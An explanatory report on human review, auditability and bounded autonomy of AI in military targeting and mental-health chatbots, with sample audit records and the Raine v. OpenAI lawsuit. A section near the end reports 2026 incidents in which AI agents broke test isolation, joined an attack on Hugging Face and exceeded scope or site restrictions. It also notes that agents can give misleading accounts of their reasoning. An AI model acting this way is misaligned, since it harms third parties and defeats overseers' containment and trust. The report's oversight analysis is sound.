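Independent information probably matters most, because without it even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority can only confirm what the software already contains, as appears to have happened at Minab.

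Küsters and Conradie argue that American and Israeli officers can formally veto any target, but that the volume of proposals, the speed of the process and the incentives officers face make a veto unlikely. Their evidence comes mostly from press investigations, so it can't establish how often officers felt unable to refuse. Their explanation is still believable, especially in a department that has told its staff to treat delay as the greater danger.

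Armed forces seem to neglect feedback. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause or order an independent audit after a strike gravely harms civilians.

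Some advice from AI can't be checked even afterwards. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, observe that when a system advises a government to start a war, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Advice about individual targets is easier to check, since investigators can usually find out whether a building was a barracks or a school.

### Measuring what a reviewer contributes

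Counting refusals is not much better than counting signatures as a way to measure whether reviewers catch errors. If two officers each review 1,000 proposed targets, 40 of them wrong, and each refuses 60, their logs will contain the same number of refusals. But the first officer might have refused 30 wrong targets and 30 valid ones, while the second refused 60 at random and stopped only two or three of the wrong ones.

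A reviewer adds judgement only if

P(refuse | wrong target) > P(refuse | valid target)

These rates are 75% and about 3% for the first officer, and both are 6% for the second. Calculating them requires knowing which targets are wrong, which is why false ones are planted among the real proposals. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. About 70 planted errors would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 75% to within ten percentage points.

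Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble real ones. A tractor labelled as a tank is too easy to catch. A clinic that the database still lists as a barracks, with the change visible only in recent images, would test whether officers look beyond the database. A military would also need a software lock to keep planted targets from reaching a weapon, and would be wise to run the test in exercises first.

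The same method can show which conditions affect how many errors officers catch. Some officers could have two minutes per target and others 15, and commanders could use the point at which detection starts to fall to limit proposals per hour. Other officers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. If they caught more of the planted errors than colleagues who saw the software's label first, the difference would measure automation bias in that unit and suggest a simple remedy, showing the label only after officers have recorded their own judgement.

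A chatbot company could place simulated conversations in its clinicians' queue, including some in which the simulated user is at risk but the detector scored them as safe. It would have to limit the number, because a clinician reviewing a simulated conversation may keep a real user waiting.

Planted errors can reveal only the kinds of failure that testers think of. Before Minab, a tester might not have thought to include a warning stored in a tool that the targeting database couldn't read. To find failures that testers don't anticipate, an armed force has to investigate its real strikes, including those that nobody has complained about.

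## Whether deployed systems can be audited

Anyone investigating a military strike, or a death that followed months of chatbot conversations, has to find out what the software did at the time. Testing the product afterwards is a poor substitute, because the supplier may have changed the model and the same message can produce a different reply. An audit of a deployed system therefore needs a record made at the time, an auditor who can read it and doesn't depend on the organisation under review, and a standard for judging what the software did.

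Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The principles accompany the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, calls to other tools, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Whoever deploys the agent should protect the log against tampering.

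This goes further than the Defense Department's "traceable" principle, which covers how engineers built a system but not what it did. It is less strict about who does the auditing, since the "authorised parties" could all work for the organisation under review. Bengio and colleagues also see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident. But none of the passages they quote from the OECD, Chinese authorities and the EU AI Act mentions tampering, so tamper-evidence is closer to a recommendation than an existing rule.

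### A record of a target and a record of a crisis

Suppose a force bombs a clinic that its database still lists as a barracks. A useful record of the recommendation might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Database entry "barracks", last reviewed 26 months earlier; satellite image from 9 days earlier | Was the information up to date? |
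| Model version | Recognition model 4.2, threshold 0.80 | Had testers approved this version and setting? |
| Output | "Barracks, in use", score 0.91 | What did the software recommend? |
| Tool use | Search of the protected-sites list failed after 5 seconds; not repeated | Which checks ran? |
| Human decision | Officer 3107 saw "no protected site found", opened the database entry but not the image, and approved after 52 seconds | Who approved the strike, and what had they seen? |
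| Outcome | Struck at 05:02; review four days later found a clinic | Whom did the strike harm? |
| Protection | Record 4417 in sequence; copy of its digital fingerprint held by the inspector general | Has anyone altered or removed it? |

If the approval log contained only the officer's number and the time, an investigator would probably blame the officer. The fuller record shows that the officer didn't open the recent image and that the software presented a failed search as a completed search that had found no protected site. More training might correct the first failure but not the second.

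If another office had stored a warning in a separate tool, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab, even this record wouldn't include it. The record also can't show whether the officer would have recognised a clinic in the image. It can't show whether the expected civilian harm was excessive unless someone wrote down an estimate before the strike.

The second record concerns a chatbot user who is later admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt:

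| Part of the record | Sample entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Seven messages sent between 23:32 and 23:40; stated age 17; earlier alert 9 days before | What did the system know about the user? |
| Model versions | Chat model 7.3; risk detector 2.8, threshold 0.60 | Which software handled the conversation? |
| Output | Risk score 0.74; fixed text with a local hotline number; ordinary chat resumed at 23:44 | Did the system recognise the risk, and how did it reply? |
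| Tool use | Alert sent to the counsellors' queue at 23:41 | Did the hand-over start? |
| Human decision | Counsellor 12 opened the alert at 07:05 and telephoned; no answer | When did a person act? |
| Outcome | No further messages; family reported the hospital admission 16 days later | What happened to the user? |
| Protection | Messages encrypted; copy of the fingerprint held by an outside auditor | Has anyone altered or removed it? |

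The detector worked, but nobody opened the alert for 7 hours and 24 minutes. This delay broke the company's rules if its crisis protocol promised contact within ten minutes, but not if it promised only to "alert a counsellor".

The outcome entry would be harder to interpret if the counsellor had called at 23:45 and the user had come to no harm. The alert might have been false, or the call might have helped. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes this problem in clinical AI generally, where acting on a warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. A company that counts every case without harm as a false alarm will underestimate its detector's accuracy.

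### Protecting the record

The fingerprint in both records is a short code that a program calculates from the record's contents. Changing a single digit in the record produces a different code. If each record also contains the previous record's fingerprint, deleting or editing an old record leaves a fingerprint that no longer matches. The organisation could hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints, so an outside body needs its own copy of them. The fingerprints don't disclose what the records contain, so even a secret targeting unit could hand them over every day.

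Fingerprints can also establish which model was running. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that combine the fingerprints of the training data, code, settings and finished model. If a supplier later substitutes an altered model, its fingerprint will not match the tested model's.

These protections do not make a log entry accurate. If the software logs an image as "viewed" whenever it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone looked at it, the fingerprint will protect a misleading entry. Detailed logs are also a target for theft, because they could reveal to an enemy what a force can detect, or expose what a teenager wrote to a mental-health system. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice that developers should secure logs separately for this reason.

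An agent can write a plausible explanation of its reasoning that leaves out what influenced its output, so an auditor should also check that explanation against the agent's inputs and tool calls.

### What developers log in practice

Few developers seem to keep records this complete. Nirujan and colleagues examined 44 studies of how people apply responsible AI principles to machine-learning systems in operation. Their most direct evidence on logging comes from a 2025 study of 85 open-source projects by Foalem and colleagues. Developers mostly logged technical information, such as training results and system performance. They rarely logged fairness measures, results for particular groups or explanations of outputs, although all the projects used software libraries designed for fairness, privacy or explanation.

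Open-source projects may never reach a hospital or an army, so this finding can't be applied directly to ChatGPT or Maven. A much larger study in the review, of 53,925 open-source repositories, similarly found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments much more than tools for checking a model after release, which take more work to install.

The review also found that existing tools tend to cover isolated parts of a system's life and rarely connect warnings, model history and human decisions. After the clinic strike, an investigator might find the image in one database, the model version in another and the officer's signature in a third, with no common number to link them. Fewer studies dealt with human oversight than with accountability or auditability, and few tested their methods over long periods of real use. The two screeners' initial agreement on the full papers was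 low (kappa = 0.28), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set of 44 studies.

### What auditors learn from different kinds of access

Earlier investigations of health and military systems show how much depends on what an auditor is allowed to see.

| Access | What investigators learned | What this access can't establish by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 suicidal patients | Why the banner was missing, or how many real users needed it |
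| Learning how it was designed | VA's suicide-prevention software ignored military sexual trauma | Whether a particular veteran went without help as a result |
| Seeing examples of real use | 79 of 135 prompts that VA staff had shared were clinical | Whether the answers harmed any patients |
| Questioning staff and reading internal files | Three of ten Pentagon project teams didn't know whether anyone would monitor outputs | Whether the outputs were right |

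Using the product is the cheapest kind of access for an auditor and the hardest for a company to prevent, but it doesn't show why the system behaves as it does. DistressBench, for instance, couldn't determine whose filter was blocking some of Claude's replies. Complete decision records would answer many such questions, but no outside auditor appears to have published a study based on them for a targeting system or a mental-health chatbot.

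An auditor also needs to choose which records to examine. Suppose officers skipped a required check in 2% of approvals. An auditor who reads 150 records picked at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the unit picks the 150 records, it can leave out every failure. Random selection is much less useful for finding rare failures than common ones. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would almost never appear among 150, so auditors should also examine every case in which someone reported harm.

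### Secrecy and divided knowledge in defence

Most military targeting records are secret, but audits are still possible because inspectors general and congressional staff can hold security clearances. In *Transforming in Contact*, an article on AI across US government agencies, Samuel (2026) proposes defining access rights in advance for inspectors general and the relevant congressional committees, with reviews on fixed dates, such as after 30, 90 and 180 days.

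Fixed dates would help because a review would no longer depend on someone complaining or a journalist finding out. If the dates had been counted from the strike on Minab, all three would have passed by the end of August. But Samuel's proposals are untested, and a review that stays classified could still leave the public without an answer. The department could at least publish how many strikes it had reviewed, how many records were incomplete and what it had changed.

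A shortage of tools on classified networks, which the Marine Corps reported to GAO, hinders audits. Records created on such a network usually have to stay there, so auditors need software on that network to search and check them.

The models are often proprietary, and the Air Force has complained that suppliers disclose too little about them. But suppliers may know as little about how the military uses their models. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see the risk scores that the government's version of Claude recorded for each prompt. A full explanation of a wrongful strike would therefore need information from both the supplier, which knows how it trained the model, and the department, which knows what its officers did with it.

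Samuel would use contracts to require suppliers to keep logs and snapshots of their software and give investigators timely access, with protection for trade secrets. The snapshots may be the most valuable part, because investigators could run the original inputs through the original model and see whether it repeats the error. Without such a contract, a supplier that replaces its models every few weeks would have little reason to keep the old ones working.

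### Private conversations and company records

Users' privacy is a better reason to restrict access to chat logs than trade secrecy. Removing names offers limited protection, because a conversation that mentions a small school, a recent bereavement and a parent's job may identify the writer to anyone who knows the family.

Researchers have partly worked around this with data such as the anonymised patterns that developers chose to give Transluce and the chat histories of 18 people in DelusionEval. A company could also let independent auditors examine conversations on its computers and take away only counts and anonymised findings. That would protect users better than sending out copies, but the auditors would need to check that the company had shown them everything.

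Courts can compel access through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The largest known example is from a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI proposed to search for the relevant conversations itself. A magistrate judge instead ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

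Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI had argued no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The objection is serious because the users were not parties to the case. Judge Stein found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the logs adequately protected the users.

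A sample of that size could reveal a lot about safety. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a dangerous reply to a suicidal user, the sample would include about 200 such replies. But the publishers obtained the logs to look for copyright infringement, and the order prevents them from simply passing the logs to suicide researchers. Discovery also usually begins after someone has been harmed and has found a lawyer.

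### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and that they discovered ChatGPT's role only by searching Adam's devices after his death.

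OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It told the court that a full reading of his chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. LexisNexis, citing NBC, notes that the company also claimed "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing".

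In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal to keep sensitive material private, but by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The people closest to a user may therefore want more disclosure than the company that holds the records does.

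To settle the dispute, a court needs the sequence of messages, with each flagged message matched to the reply that followed it. The totals each side cites aren't enough. The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but that count would include any reply that offered a suicide hotline. The 100 referrals OpenAI cites could have come at the right moments or long before the worst ones.

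It also matters whether the scores came from OpenAI's records or from a later analysis by the family's lawyers. Outside developers can use OpenAI's moderation tool, and a user's devices would not normally hold internal risk scores. If the lawyers ran the messages through the tool later, their figures would show what it can detect, not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. Discovery could establish where the scores came from.

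The case is still at an early stage. Superior Court of California (2026) records list it among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which a judge considered for coordination on 30 January. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Swift wrote that the number could reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

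#### Recording a failure and preventing one

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's system could detect danger, but its warnings didn't trigger any action that could have prevented harm. A log of 377 flags would help investigators afterwards, but a flag could have protected Adam only if it had changed what the chatbot did or brought in another person.

The alleged figures also suggest that such a connection would have needed to use the weekly count of flags. Adam's last image, which showed preparations for suicide, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, so no threshold for single images would have caught it. A rule that called in a trained person after ten flags in a week would have been triggered before the weekly count passed 20. We don't know how many other users would have triggered the same rule, and a company would have to find out before adopting it.

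The parents fault OpenAI for not ending the conversations, but ending a chat may leave a suicidal person alone, and researchers have criticised chatbots for doing it. Handing the user over to a person is safer if someone is available. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced alerts that tell parents when their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also promised a feature for notifying an adult user's chosen contact. Both features are meant to alert a person when the system detects a problem, but neither guarantees that the person will see the message in time.

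Nirujan and colleagues cite research showing that badly tuned monitoring systems produce so many unhelpful alerts that engineers begin to ignore them or switch them off. An auditor should therefore check both whether the system recorded each kind of alert and what happened afterward.

Lawsuits like this one also give companies a reason to record less. A stored risk score can become evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, while a company that never calculated the score can say it didn't know. A legal duty to keep such records would remove that advantage, but the EU AI Act's logging duty won't cover most general assistants.

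## Whether a system's autonomy can be kept within set limits

With bounded autonomy, engineers decide beforehand where, when and how a system may act alone. They aim to prevent failures such as a wrongful strike or a user's death, which complete records can only help investigators explain afterwards. How well the limits work depends largely on what enforces them.

An external limit is one that separate hardware or software enforces, whatever the model outputs. A behavioural limit is one that developers train or instruct the model to keep. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to spend no more than $50 on office supplies. It can give the agent a payment card with a $50 limit, or it can tell the agent not to spend more. With the card limit, the bank would decline the payment even if a persuasive seller talked the agent into a $70 order.

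| External limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A flight computer compares positions with a boundary | The position is wrong, or civilians enter the area |
| Time | A clock disarms the weapon or ends the session | Conditions change before the time is up |
| Target class | Fixed code permits attacks only on certain labels | The recognition model applies the wrong label |
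| Tools | The system has access only to listed software | A listed tool gives more access than engineers realised |
| Spending | The bank refuses payments above a cap | Several agents each stay under the cap |
| Required approval | A software lock waits for a named person | The person approves without checking |
| Stop command | A separate channel cuts power or access | The enemy jams it, or nobody uses it in time |

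The limit on target class is only partly external. The rule "attack only radar vehicles" may be fixed code, but it depends on a trained model to identify radar vehicles.

The ten principles for AI agents that accompany the Singapore Consensus include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and interruptibility, which means people can stop it. Contributors say that some of these practices are better established than others, and that researchers are still working out how to manage groups of agents.

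### A munition confined to an area and a time

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target. Suppose an officer launches one against air-defence radars and confines it to a box of 4 by 5 kilometres for 30 minutes. Before each attack, a flight computer separate from the recognition model makes four checks:

1. The target, as well as the drone, is inside the box.
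2. The drone will hit the target before the 30 minutes are up.
3. The recognition model has labelled the target a radar vehicle, with a score above the threshold that testers approved.
4. The operator has not sent a stop command.

If one of the first three checks fails, the drone keeps circling. When the time runs out or the operator sends a stop command, it disarms and comes down at a spot the officer chose in advance. The first check has to cover the target because a drone just inside the boundary could otherwise hit a vehicle well outside it.

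An enemy will probably try to jam the radio link, which would make the stop command useless. Designers can have the drone abandon its mission when it loses the link, but then jamming alone can defeat it. They can instead let it attack only a target the operator has already selected, or let it keep choosing targets until its time limit expires, with no one able to intervene.

In 2012, the US Department of Defense prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from being designed to select and engage new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence. A weapon designed to behave this way would still fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and so would usually need senior review, but designers now have to work that out from the definitions.

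Jamming can also undermine the boundary, because a drone that loses satellite navigation has to estimate its position from its own movements. The error in that estimate grows, so the drone could leave the box while its log still showed it inside. If the error grows by 100 metres a minute, the drone could be a kilometre off after ten minutes. To be sure of staying inside, it would then have to keep a kilometre away from every edge, which would cut the usable area from 20 square kilometres to six. After 20 minutes there would be no usable area left, and the drone should stop.

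### The directive's clause on time and area

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires such limits but sets no figures. Weapons must complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the 2012 version set limits only on time. The new version added limits on area and left room for other constraints. It also requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will meet the standard, where the old version said "ensure". Scharre calls this requirement softer, and it is also more realistic because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

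A larger weakness is that the commander's intention sets the limit. A commander who wants a drone to search for targets over 500 square kilometres for six hours can comply as fully as one who chooses a small area for half an hour. The clause is also stricter for weapons that need senior review, because officials must verify that their design keeps engagements within the limits. For other weapons, the department relies on testing, training and procedures together, so a force might meet the standard partly by telling operators when to recall a drone.

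### Who is inside the boundary

Even a boundary that perfectly confines the drone doesn't control who else enters the box. If one civilian vehicle enters per mission and the recognition model again mistakes 2% of such vehicles for targets, the drone will wrongly target an average of one vehicle every 50 missions. If a closed road diverts traffic through the box and 20 vehicles enter per mission, the average rises to one every two and a half missions, although the drone and its limits haven't changed.

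The 2% figure may not hold either, because it describes performance on images like those the testers used. A model trained on pictures of dry summer fields may do much worse when snow covers the vehicles, and an enemy can build decoys. Engineers can make the drone hold back when an image looks too unfamiliar, but they have to choose the threshold, and the software that measures unfamiliarity can also be wrong.

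### A chatbot confined to coaching

A chatbot's developers mostly have to limit its topics, tools and time. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that coaches people who want to sleep better and manage their workload. The company sets behavioural limits by instructing the model to avoid diagnosis and medication advice, and to encourage anyone at risk to seek help.

The company can add external limits. The coach has no web access, and a server ends each session after 40 minutes unless the user may be at risk. A separate risk detector scores every message together with the past week's history. If the score passes a threshold, the server disconnects the coach, shows a local crisis number and calls a counsellor. Only the counsellor can reconnect the coach.

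Without that last rule, a user could write "I'm fine, let's get back to my sleep plan" and the coach would carry on. In the invented crisis record above, ordinary chat resumed more than seven hours before a counsellor opened the alert.

The company also needs a plan for when no counsellor answers, which is the chatbot's equivalent of a lost link. Reconnecting the coach would return the user to software that isn't designed for a crisis, but leaving the user without a reply could also be dangerous. A better fallback might be a restricted mode that keeps the conversation going but only helps the user stay safe and reach a person.

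None of this helps if the detector misses the danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. At the time, ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger and could have reinforced the belief. A sleep coach's risk detector might similarly misclassify an enthusiastic message as progress.

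### When safeguards weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT had both kinds of limit in August 2025. OpenAI had trained the model to refer suicidal users to a hotline, and separate classifiers blocked replies that broke its safety rules. Both sometimes failed. The classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but then give a harmful answer many messages later.

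Long conversations would produce more failures even if the training didn't degrade. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 times, a user who receives 300 replies has a 26% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

If the failure rate per reply is 0.1% for the first 100 replies, 0.2% for the next 100 and 0.4% for the last 100, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 50%. Testers need the failure rate at each stage of a conversation, as well as the share of conversations that go wrong, to tell whether a safeguard is weakening.

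About a week after describing the problem, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. By October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up gradually.

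Later independent tests only partly confirm that the problem has eased. Transluce's evidence of improvement came from fairly short conversations. DelusionEval still found more harmful replies as chat histories grew, although GPT-5.2 did not deteriorate in another test. No outside researcher appears to have checked OpenAI's 95% figure over weeks of use. A weekly risk count on a separate server would not weaken as a chat grew longer, but it would omit any risks the detector missed.

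### AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Incidents in 2026 showed that capable agents can get past external limits too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity test in July. About 1,200 communicated anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

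In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so keeping to the task depended mainly on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude went past restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

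These agents were neither weapons nor support chatbots, and the two cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that customers normally get. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later tested its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a consumer product would break its limits.

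A limit remains external to a system only while the system cannot alter or bypass whatever enforces it. The recognition model in a simple munition outputs only labels and scores, so it cannot rewrite the flight computer's software. An agent that can write and run code may find a flaw in the software that confines it. This danger is therefore greater for projects such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, which is developing agents for battle management, than for a simple munition.

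Both companies responded mainly by strengthening external limits:

- OpenAI is isolating its test environments more thoroughly and restricting their internet access. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training by trial and error or in evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible.
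- Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports.

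The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies also slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither stopped entirely.

Blocking an action before it runs is safer than catching it afterward, because an agent that acts every five seconds could take 360 actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Stronger limits also cost money. OpenAI expected its new controls to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A company selling a cheap wellness app may be less willing to pay for comparable protection.

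### Narrow systems with long records

The best reply to these incidents is that general-purpose agents are the wrong comparison for the narrow machines that hospitals and armed forces have relied on for decades. Those machines act alone within external limits.

An implantable defibrillator is an example of a system that acts autonomously within set limits. It monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without waiting for human approval. A doctor sets the heart rate at which it may act, the device can give only a few kinds of treatment, and staff can suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over it. The MADIT-II trial, published in 2002, followed 1,232 people with weakened hearts after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

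Air defence has a more mixed record. Ships have carried automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980, and the American directive exempts many such supervised defences from senior review. Even specialists have misunderstood how much autonomy the policy allows. In February 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that a person had to authorise each engagement, but the policy does not require this, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

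Limiting a system to a class of targets can fail to protect friendly aircraft if the class is defined too broadly. In one of the two Patriot accidents of 2003, an American battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew, after its software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

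These records support the use of narrow limits on autonomy in stable conditions. A defibrillator measures one patient's heart, and doctors can usually establish afterwards whether a shock was needed. A loitering munition has a harder task, more like the Patriot's, because aircraft and vehicles vary and the enemy is trying to deceive it. A coaching chatbot may have few tools, but its users can raise any subject, so neither record provides much evidence about it.

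### Testing before widening a limit

An army might want to double the area in which a drone may operate, or a company might want to offer its automated mental-health coach to people with mild depression. Good results under the old limit are not enough to justify the change, because the wider limit brings in new conditions. Under the Department of Defense directive, a change that gives a weapon a new "operating state" can require tests tailored to that state, but the department doesn't specify how many tests.

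If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a drone would wrongly attack fewer than one vehicle per 1,000 missions, they would need at least about 3,000 missions without a wrongful attack. The trials must take place in conditions like those where the force will use the drone, so 3,000 flights over the same empty desert wouldn't be enough. Simulations could supply many of the trials if real flights showed that the simulator predicted the drone's mistakes.

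Testers should also try to break the limit. They could feed the drone false positions, jam its link and drive unfamiliar vehicles into the box. They could run conversations of hundreds of messages with the coach and leave the counsellor's telephone unanswered. After that, the system could run under the wider limit without acting on its own decisions. The drone would fly unarmed and record what it would have attacked, while the coach would draft replies for a clinician to approve.

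Medicine has gone further and tested a limit in a randomised trial. In MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, researchers gave 1,500 patients defibrillators with different settings. Devices that acted only at 200 beats a minute or more were much less likely to give unnecessary treatment than those with the conventional setting, which began at 170. The risk of death was also about half as high. The narrower limit was better in this case, which doctors might not have learned by counting only the lives that defibrillators saved.

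A chatbot company could similarly compare hand-over thresholds within a range that clinicians considered safe. An army could vary the size of the box in exercises, but it couldn't ethically do so in live strikes near civilians. Before either test, the organisation should decide what failure rate it would accept and what later result would make it tighten the limit again.

Military planners may have little time for such tests. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will combine its scattered drone efforts, to start operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports milestones that include choosing a commander, creating robotics careers and seeking new buying powers from Congress. None of these milestones covers how the command will decide when a weapon is ready to act alone over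 a larger area or for a longer time.
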